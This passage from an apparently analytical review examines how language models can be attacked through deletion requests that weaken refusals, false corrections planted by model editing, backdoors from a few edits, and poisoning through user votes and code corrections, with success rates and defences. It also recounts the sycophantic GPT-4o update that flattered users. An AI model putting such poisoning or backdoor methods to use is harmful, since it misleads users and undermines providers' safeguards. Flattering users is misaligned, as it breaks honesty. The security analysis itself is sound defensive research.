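The harmful-response rate on Hex-PHI rose from 7.7% to 17.0%, or from about 23 of the 300 prompts to 51. The difference is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data barely changed the rate, which suggests the content of the upload mattered. The upload passed OpenAI's checks on the data and on the finished model. The team reported the weakness to OpenAI.

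This is good evidence that preference tuning can weaken a commercial model's refusals, but it is weaker evidence about deletion requests because the customer chose the preferred answers and some of the training settings, which someone requesting a deletion could not do. The upload also changed only the customer's own copy of GPT-4o. A successful attack through a real deletion channel would be worse because it could change the model everyone uses.

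The team offers two reasons why the effect was much smaller than in the open-weight models. OpenAI may have filtered some harmful answers as the model produced them, and its service restricts the training settings, so the team could not tune the attack as they had for Llama and Phi. GPT-4o's refusals may also have been harder to unlearn. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

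### Repeating safety training

A provider could repeat safety training after every unlearning run, but Song and colleagues argue that this takes too much computation to do often. They add that deletion requests are urgent because the model may be revealing private or harmful information. The attacker can therefore exploit the period between a quick deletion and the next round of safety training.

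The point about cost is fair if the provider repeats the whole process. *TRACE* (2026) also calls full retraining for safety prohibitively expensive, though for a service with a separate model for every customer. But a provider may need only a brief repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples and then trained them on a single refusal example. The harmful fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to zero. The repair also lowered Mistral's rate from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning.

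In the team's timed comparison, the repair took one or two minutes of processor time and had almost no effect on general ability. It also worked on OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 model with ten examples, the minimum the company's service requires. The choice of example mattered, since some other examples left an older Llama model with a harmful-response rate of up to 16.4%.

Guo and colleagues found a similar result with a few more examples. Ten refusals reversed the damage from 100 harmless training examples, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. The repaired models mostly kept their general ability, although one lost about 11 points on a reading test. The quick recovery fits their finding that the model still detects harmful requests after it stops refusing them.

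A provider can also avoid the gap in time by unlearning the data and repairing refusals on a copy of the model, and releasing the copy only when both are complete. The extra few minutes hardly matter when the law allows a month to respond. One repair can also cover many requests. OpenAI received about 2,000 deletion requests a day in 2024. Even if all of them required unlearning, which is very unlikely, the company could process each day's requests together and repair the model once.

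Song and colleagues' reply therefore looks weak on both effort and timing. The better objection is that nobody has shown the repair works after a malicious deletion. In all the experiments that repaired models with one or a few examples, the damage came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a compliant answer more likely while leaving the refusal in place, whereas unlearning makes the refusal itself less likely, which may be harder to reverse. However, models often recover unlearned material after a little further training, and there is no obvious reason why refusals should be an exception.

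*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that further safety training only partly undid the damage from harmful fine-tuning, often with a slight loss of ability. With some training methods, it also reduced the safety of models that already had robust safeguards. A provider that routinely repeated safety training without first testing for damage could therefore make a sound model less safe.

The repair could also bring back data that someone legitimately asked to delete. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn ten of the fictional authors in TOFU and then trained it on harmless questions. Questions about other authors, worded like the deleted ones, revived the forgotten names more readily than differently worded questions about the forgotten authors. Rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return.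 The team did not test safety training. Refusals of harmful requests look very different from questions about an author's name, so the risk may be small, but a provider would still have to check whether the deleted data had returned after the repair.

### Protecting refusals during the update

A provider can also try to prevent the damage by fine-tuning with LoRA instead of updating the whole model. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, the harmful-response rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with a full update. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate rose to 44.8%. LoRA also doesn't protect against an update that targets refusals, since Mushtaq and colleagues used it to remove Mistral's refusals.

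The system in *From Anchors to Supervision* blocks the attack earlier by accepting only a brief identifier from the requester. The provider writes the forget set by questioning its own model, so the attacker cannot insert text about refusals. In a test on real famous people, this forget set removed more knowledge than the benchmark's own. Under negative preference optimisation, the model's score on the targeted people fell from 0.68 to 0.33, compared with 0.64 using the benchmark's set. It also did more damage to knowledge of related facts, cutting that score from 0.69 to 0.40. Nobody has tested the system against an attack on refusals, though the published attack requires the attacker to supply text for the forget set, which this system does not allow.

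Two other defences from 2026 protect different things. Li and colleagues, in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, estimate which protected people, brands or topics a deletion might damage, and restore the model's knowledge of them afterwards without reviving what the requester asked to remove. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, cite Song and colleagues' attack as evidence that unlearning is fragile, but their own method aims to stop hazardous knowledge from returning after later training. It multiplies the update to each weight by

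$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha f}$$

where $f$ measures how much the weight matters to the data that should stay, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the protection. A second factor limits changes to weights that did not help to produce the unwanted text. If a provider included refusals in the data used to calculate $f$, the first factor might shield them too. It could work poorly if refusals depend on the same weights as the text to be deleted, because the provider would then have to choose between protecting the refusals and completing the deletion.

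## False corrections through model editing

An attacker could use a false correction request to put a false claim into a model. Deletion requests give attackers only rough control over what the model says in place of the deleted material, but a correction request lets them specify the replacement. If a provider believed the request and edited the model's weights to match, everyone who asked about that topic could get the attacker's answer.

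Model editing alters a chosen fact or behaviour through a small, targeted change to a model's weights or attached memory. It works well enough to change the answer to one direct question, but it is much less reliable when an attacker wants the model to reason from the false fact or wants to change many facts one after another.

### How an edit replaces one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a widely used method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts, they garbled the subject's name in 1,000 statements. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original internal activity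 one piece at a time. Restoring a single middle layer at the last word of the subject's name brought back up to 8.7 points.

Each of these layers contains a matrix of weights, $W$, which the team treats as a lookup table. The input to the matrix is a key $k$ that encodes the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that encodes what the model associates with it. ROME finds the key $k_*$ for the chosen subject and searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then replaces $W$ with

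$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys that the layer already uses, which the team estimates from Wikipedia text. Many matrices would map $k_*$ to $v_*$, and the edited matrix is the one that causes the smallest total squared change to the outputs for the existing keys.

Suppose that $W$ and $C$ are both the two-dimensional identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. An edit should map the key $(1,0)$ to the value $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and the new matrix is

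$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$, as intended, and the key $(0,1)$ still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which used to give $(0.8, 0.6)$, now gives $(0, 1.4)$. If that key belonged to another person with a similar name, the correction would also have changed what the model associates with that person.

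In general, the output for a key $k$ moves by a fraction $s$ of the intended change:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

In the example, $s$ is 0 for $(0,1)$ and 0.8 for $(0.8,0.6)$. A more realistic $C$ changes which keys the spillover affects most. Suppose the layer's existing keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.8,0.6)$ nine times. Then $s$ falls to 0.19 for $(0.8,0.6)$ but becomes −1.02 for $(0,1)$, whose output changes from $(0,1)$ to about $(1.02,-0.02)$. The update now changes the common key's output less and the rare key's output more. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid disturbing either kind of key, but a provider that checked only well-known subjects after a correction could still miss damage to obscure ones.

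In a test on real text, the editing method ROME was used to make 7,500 false edits to GPT-2 XL, each starting from the original model. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases for the edited wording and 96.4% for rewordings. The edits had only a modest effect on related subjects, for which the true answer should have remained more probable. It did in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so an edit to where the Space Needle is does not change the model's answer about which landmark Seattle is known for.

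### Many facts at once, or no change to the weights

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the differences between the wanted and current values in a matrix $R$, then adds

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

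to the weights, where $C_0$ plays the role of $C$. MEMIT spreads this change over several layers. Unlike ROME, it does not force the new value exactly. With $C_0$ equal to the identity, a single-layer update would move the output for $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5,0.5)$. With 10,000 false facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the false answer became more probable in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% for rewordings. The same number of ROME edits, made one after another, left both figures at about 50%.

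A provider can also correct a model without changing its original weights. In-context correction adds the new statement to the prompt, while external memory stores corrections in a separate component that the model uses when a question matches one of them. A false correction misleads users under either method, but the provider can delete it, which ends its effect and changes nothing else. Removing one edit from the weights is harder, especially if the provider has since made other edits and kept no earlier copy of the weights.

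### Who makes the edit

A person who submits a false correction request must convince the provider, which decides whether to change the weights, how to phrase the edit and what to test. Someone with editing access can make all of these decisions without anyone's approval.

The published experiments on malicious editing cover the second attacker, because the researchers edit the false statements into the model themselves. Their results show what could happen after a provider accepts a false correction, but not how often a provider would accept one. A requester who had to pass a review would presumably choose something plausible and hard to check, such as a change of director at an obscure company.

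It is unclear whether any large commercial provider lets customers make ROME-style edits to a hosted model. ROME has to read the model's internal activations and change its weights, which an ordinary chat interface or API does not allow. The closest established equivalent is fine-tuning, such as the OpenAI service that Song and colleagues used to weaken GPT-4o's refusals. Customers can also make in-context corrections for users of their own products by writing the hosted model's system prompt or adding to a memory it reads. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit any of its weights.

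### False claims and bias from a single edit

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested false edits on five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the false claims were about everyday matters, such as vaccines containing microchips, and others used specialist terms from fields such as medicine and geology. The team inserted each claim by using ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, or adding the claim to the prompt. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered with the false claim after a ROME edit. The indirect questions used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

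| Model | Everyday claim, direct question | Everyday claim, indirect question | Specialist claim, direct question | Specialist claim, indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 72% | 52% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 55% | 83% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 53% | 58% | 13% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 23% | 53% | 6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 49% | 80% | 13% |

Almost none of the models gave these answers before the edit. Adding the claim to the prompt worked better than ROME in most cases, succeeding on 76% to 99% of direct questions for everyday claims. Fine-tuning varied most, from 29% to 88%.

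Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday misinformation is easier to inject than specialist misinformation. On indirect questions, this was true with every model and method, but on direct questions, specialist claims were easier to inject in 6 of the 15 combinations. A model therefore seems to repeat a false specialist claim mainly when a question is worded like the edit, so fewer users would come across it. Those users would also find it harder to recognise as false.

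The team then injected sentences that link a bad quality to one gender or race. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave the biased answer to 92% of the questions about the injected gender claims, up from 44%, and to 100% of those about race, up from 14.8%. Injecting a single sentence about gender also raised the model's bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation. This effect was much stronger with ROME and fine-tuning than with a biased sentence in the prompt. The researchers call the result catastrophic for the model's fairness.

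That may be too strong. The test's questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the unbiased response is "unknown", and the score counts any response that names a person or group as biased. The edits replaced "unknown" with the name of a group. A model that had only learned to stop saying "unknown" would therefore score worse in every category, even if it had picked up no new prejudice about religion. Such a model would still be worse to use for hiring or lending, but the result is weaker evidence that one stereotype leads to others.

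Single edits barely changed scores on general tests, as expected when only one fact has changed. Llama 3 answered 62.4% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly before editing, 61.1% after a false ROME edit, and 59.9% after a genuine ROME correction. A provider could not use such tests to tell a malicious edit from a genuine one. Questions about the edited subject and closely related subjects would be a better check.

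### Backdoors from 15 examples

An edit can also make a model give a chosen answer when its input contains a trigger. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, edits in a backdoor, and republishes it as a good general-purpose model. Unlike attackers who hide backdoors with camouflage, this attacker doesn't need access to anyone's training data or have to make a deletion request.

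A factual edit can use one key because a subject's name produces a similar key wherever it appears. A trigger has to work in any text, but its key varies with the words around it. BadEdit therefore collects keys for the trigger from several texts and gives each a value that leads to the attacker's answer. It also edits in the correct answers to clean versions of the same texts, so that the model keeps behaving normally without the trigger.

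With 15 examples, BadEdit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and about six on GPT-J. When both models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger produced the attacker's answer every time. Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning with the same number of examples succeeded 73.7% of the time on GPT-2 XL and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter. BadEdit lowered that score only from 44.5 to 44.3.

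The backdoor also largely survived further training. After training on 67,349 clean reviews, it still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89.3% in GPT-J. It weakened more on a conversational task, where general instruction training reduced its success from about 96% to 83% or 84%. Both models were already old when the team tested them. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of reviews correctly, little better than guessing. However, the backdoor worked just as well when examples raised the model's accuracy to 86%.

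*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used editing to plant backdoors in Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, more capable chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The method needed at most 30 examples and less than 500 seconds. It picks a trigger word that fits naturally into the user's instruction, and the model then completes the user's task while adding the attacker's content to the answer. This would give a user less reason for suspicion than a plainly wrong label.

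### Questions that take several steps

A false correction does more harm if the model also draws conclusions from it. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would, if it were consistent, tell visitors to bring euros. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models draw such conclusions, using questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. The table shows its results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns give the share of multi-step questions for which the model gave the answer that would be correct if the false facts were true.

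| Method | Where the false fact goes | False facts recalled directly | Multi-step answers before | Multi-step answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Weights | 100% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT | Weights | 92.0% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| IKE | Prompt | 55.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| WISE | Added memory | 100% | 13.3% | 47.9% |

ROME made the model repeat every false fact, but the share of false conclusions rose by only about 5 percentage points. The gap between repeating false facts and drawing conclusions from them was similar in Mistral and Qwen models of about the same size. Part of the reason may be that small models are bad at multi-step questions even without edits. But WISE more than tripled the share of false conclusions in the same model, so the way ROME and MEMIT store a fact must also be part of the reason.

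False facts supplied from outside the weights led stronger models to false conclusions much more often. With PokeMQA, a method designed to bring corrections into multi-step answers, GPT-4 reached the false conclusion 69.5% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 70.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rate dropped to 46% when the researchers supplied all 3,000 sets of edits at once. Mao and colleagues take the high rates in stronger models as a sign that better reasoning can make a model more vulnerable. But an honest provider would want a model to reason well from supplied corrections, so the danger depends on who can write to the prompt or memory. If a provider stored accepted correction requests in such a memory, false ones would be more likely to influence the model's answers but also easier to withdraw.

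The team describes malicious edits as difficult to detect because the model's general abilities survive. Its figures for bias edits are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they add no independent support. But in another of the team's own tests, which asked Llama 3 questions whose answers should not have changed, only 41.7% of the answers stayed the same after editing with ROME. An auditor who asked such questions would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

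### How dangerous is editing?

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that model editing poses serious safety risks that researchers and regulators have largely overlooked. The tools are free, fast and simple enough for people with little programming experience. MEMIT can edit ten facts into a 7-billion-weight Llama model in under three minutes. The paper cites published demonstrations of misuse, including one in which editing a single unethical response into a model weakened its refusals on other topics. Websites that host open models also let people upload altered versions without checking the changes. Users tend to dismiss a strange answer as an ordinary AI mistake, and few laws mention this kind of tampering.

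Most of the attackers in this argument already have the model's weights. They republish altered open models, perhaps under a name close to the original, or work for the company that owns the model. Youssef and colleagues accept that most people use commercial chatbots and are not exposed to republished models, but argue that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves. This is a fair answer for a limited group of users, but it is not evidence that an outsider could edit a commercial chatbot. The paper gives no example of anyone harmed by a maliciously edited model.

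Someone who holds the weights could also fine-tune the model, but Youssef and colleagues argue that an edit is narrower. Tests for bias and misinformation usually look for broad patterns, which a model with one false fact may not show. This seems right, but a narrower change gives an attacker an advantage only if the edit works outside the laboratory.

That advantage depends on how well edits hold up in ordinary use, which the usual tests overstate. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that success fell from about 96% under the usual scoring to 38.5% when Llama 2 had to answer questions normally. The usual tests give the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it produces each new one, and stop it once the answer is long enough. Without this help, an edited model often gives the new answer and then repeats it endlessly or contradicts it.

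The 38.5% is an average over six methods, and an attacker would choose one of the more effective ones. ROME still succeeded 58.5% of the time and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, while one memory-based method succeeded only 1.2% of the time. WISE scored 12.1% on Llama 3 here, compared with 100% in EditRisk-Bench. Differences in scoring are a likely reason for the gap, and they make the near-perfect figures in papers on malicious editing hard to take at face value.

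Edits can also be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that an edited model tends to give the new answer even when the question is negated, which suggests the edit created a shortcut to certain words. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3, a much larger model with 70 billion weights. A recent editing method related to ROME did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the rest unchanged. Claims placed in the prompt instead did affect the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

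Fine-tuning on invented documents had a deeper effect. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks and usually defended it through four rounds of argument with another model. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on texts describing a different law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

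These results weaken the case against quick edits, but they make false corrections in general more worrying. A plausible false claim is easier to implant and more likely to get past a reviewer. A provider that wanted its genuine corrections to hold in every context would also have good reason to use the document method, which would make any false correction it accepted hold just as well.

Repeated edits damage a model, which is a serious problem for providers but less of an obstacle for attackers, who may need only one edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% and MEMIT's to 0.2% or less. Averaged over all the methods, only about 21% of unrelated answers stayed the same. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J lost a little over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME,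 but that MEMIT's edits also increasingly affected other facts. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved versions of ROME have fixed the collapses that some single edits caused, but the ROME that failed in Yang and colleagues' test was already an improved version.

OpenAI received roughly 77,000 correction requests in 2024. If only a tenth of them concerned a model's answers, a company that applied each of those as a separate edit would reach 1,000 edits in about seven weeks. An attacker could speed this up by submitting true but trivial corrections, which would pass any accuracy check. Applying the edits in one large batch helps MEMIT, but even then its success rate stayed below 30% for 1,000 edits in Yang and colleagues' tests.

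## Poisoning through ratings and other user feedback

A false correction request works only if the provider accepts it or the requester already has editing access. A thumbs-up may enter the training data without either approval or editing access. An attacker who can get a model to make a false statement can rate that statement highly and hope that the next update makes the model more likely to repeat it.

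In tests on a small model, a few hundred such votes changed which of two statements the model preferred, but had much less effect on its answers to ordinary questions.

### From a vote to a change in the weights

In 2023, ChatGPT users could vote on an answer, add a comment, or request a second answer and say whether it was better. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on answers that users had flagged as non-factual, together with other labelled comparisons. A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and the provider trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The feedback helped to reduce false statements, so ratings can evidently affect the factual content of a model's answers as well as their tone.

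A provider can also train on votes without a reward model. One method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a vote $f$, which is 1 for thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. Let $r_\theta$ measure how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The provider then minimises

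$$L_{KTO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z(x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the two-dimensional example, $z(x)$ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, and $\beta$ sets how soon the loss levels off. If $z$ is treated as fixed, each vote pushes $r_\theta$ up or down with a strength of

$$\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big), \qquad u = f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z(x)\,]$$

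which is $\beta/4$ at the start. The push weakens as the model changes, but slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and little overall drift, an answer that has become ten times as likely still gets 99% of the original push. The loss therefore does little to stop a moderate change, such as a rare false claim becoming a common one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

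$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\,]\big)\Big]$$

This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A model can widen the gap by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the preferred answer becomes no more likely.

### Why unrelated ratings do not cancel the attack

Thousands of honest users won't necessarily outvote one dishonest user on a given claim, because most of them vote on recipes, code and homework instead.

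Suppose a model chooses a false claim over a true one 5% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.94. An attacker casts 200 votes for the claim, and each adds 0.02 to the log-odds. Honest users cast 1,800 votes on other subjects, and each also moves the log-odds by 0.02, but up or down at random. The attacker's votes add up to

$$200 \times 0.02 = 4$$

while the honest votes mostly cancel one another, leaving a typical total of

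$$0.02 \times \sqrt{1800} \approx 0.85$$

in either direction. The attacker's votes alone raise the log-odds to 1.06, or a 74% chance of choosing the false claim. With the honest votes added, the chance typically ends up between 55% and 87%. It would take 40,000 unrelated votes for their typical total to match the attacker's, and even then they would be as likely to help the attacker as to hinder. If each unrelated vote moved the log-odds only a tenth as far, which seems more realistic, it would take 4 million. By contrast, 200 votes against the false claim would cancel the attack.

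The sum assumes the provider trains on every vote once. If it trained on a random sample of fixed size, more honest votes would mean fewer of the attacker's votes in the sample. Honest votes may also have a slight common direction, for instance if users generally reward accuracy.

### An attacker with only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data usually let the attacker write the answers too. The attacker uses prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce a false statement, then votes for that statement when it appears or against the truthful alternative.

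The team trained Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO on a mixture of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback from a public dataset. Some false claims were about an invented animal, and others were fake financial headlines about Apple, the US central bank, the stock market and unemployment. In the multiple-choice tests, the model counted as poisoned on a question if it gave the false statement a higher probability than the truthful one.

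| False content | Who wrote the rated answers | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | False choice without poison | False choice with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | The model | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animal | The attacker | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| Financial news | The model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | The model | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
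| Insecure code | The model | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The attacker lost some power by not writing the answers, but kept most of it. The model's general knowledge, measured by a short version of MMLU, hardly changed.

The financial news results broadly support the arithmetic about unrelated votes. With five times as much ordinary feedback, the increase caused by the attack fell from 58 percentage points to 41. Dilution therefore helped a little more than the arithmetic predicts, but most of the attack's effect remained. These figures are fairly reliable because each is an average of 240 training runs.

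Hilel and colleagues took the ordinary feedback from a dataset Zephyr had already been trained on, so that these honest examples would change the model as little as possible. Fresh feedback from real users might interfere more with the poisoning.

When the researchers made open-ended requests for code, 60% of the model's answers contained the security flaw that the attacker had voted for. False claims spread much less easily. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers to open questions repeated the false claims. A user who asks a chatbot about Apple doesn't normally get two statements to choose between, so the 16% is a better guide to the harm than the 85%. The code flaw may have spread more easily because it is a small change to an answer that the model would have written anyway.

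The attack was also much weaker with DPO, with success rates of 11% and 5%. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that a few hundred votes are enough to make a model write insecure code, but the multiple-choice test in the table used 2,000. Hilel and colleagues tried only one code flaw, two invented animals and four headlines, and they did not test a commercial model. They acknowledge that providers may already filter out such feedback.

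*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness under DPO when a tenth of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model, although both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs. Learning which of two answers to prefer is evidently easier than learning to write the preferred one. This probably also explains why Hilel and colleagues' multiple-choice figures are so much higher than their figure for open questions about false claims.

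### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or the share?

A large provider may have millions of ratings. If an attacker needs to supply 10% of them, as in the test with the invented animal, one person could not realistically cast enough. If 200 ratings are enough regardless of the total, one person could cast them in a few days.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text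 as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a provider does with ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

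These attackers wrote the training text themselves, and a trigger is easier to teach than a false claim. Ordinary data almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor. A false claim about Apple conflicts with what the model has already learned about Apple, and perhaps with honest ratings on the same subject. The near-constant number is therefore most likely to carry over to claims about obscure people and products, where the model has learned little and few other users vote. It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. In another of the team's tests, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive realistic safety training.

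Research on preference data has mostly reported poisoned data as a share of the dataset. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoned preferences grew log-linearly with their share of the data. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because if the dataset's size is fixed, the number and share of poisoned preferences rise together, and the experiment can't show which one matters.

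### Corrections to suggested code

Users of coding assistants give feedback by accepting, dismissing or rewriting suggestions. Rewriting gives an attacker more control than voting, because the attacker writes the text that the model will learn from.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, built a code-completion system that regularly retrained on its users' corrections. They used poisoned corrections to plant three backdoors, which made the system suggest an outdated security protocol, an advertisement or a malicious software package. With nine poisoned corrections among about 85,000, the backdoors worked 68.6%, 20.5% and 28.7% of the time, respectively. At ten times that share, all three worked at least 94% of the time.

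The success rates of the backdoors planted with the fewest examples fell to zero after four more rounds of training on clean feedback. Backdoors whose examples made up 1% of one round's feedback still had success rates of between 31% and 96% after the same four rounds. An attacker could restore a faded backdoor by submitting the poisoned corrections again.

The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of feedback that is poisoned, and that each account contributes an average amount. If success depends on the number of poisoned items instead, a single account could submit nine corrections in a day.

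Sun and colleagues also attacked a system that stores users' corrections and shows similar ones to the model as examples, without retraining it. The system's quality rules accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections. But the harmful suggestion appeared for only 0.6% to 8.8% of test requests, mostly because a stored correction had to match the new request and the model had to follow it. Both systems ran locally, and the one that retrained used a model with 350 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

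### Ratings that changed ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer is

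$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,R_i(x,y)$$

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the votes 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points, but if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

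OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its tests before release had looked good, partly because none measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, as would be expected for a model that pleases people too much. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test and trial results.

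The votes were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects of these changes from those of the votes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collected and used feedback.

The episode confirms that ordinary users' votes can influence the weights of a very widely used model and help change its behaviour noticeably. It is much weaker evidence that one attacker could do the same. The flattery came from a preference that many users shared, and anyone trying to shift ChatGPT's general tone would have to outvote them. An attacker promoting a false claim about a small company would face far less opposition, but the claim would still have to score well with a reward model trained on many other judgements.

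Some services learn from users with much less delay. Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people using it, and a summary on daily.dev gives the interval between new versions as five hours. For an earlier feature that suggests code as the user types, Cursor describes a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward is

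$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

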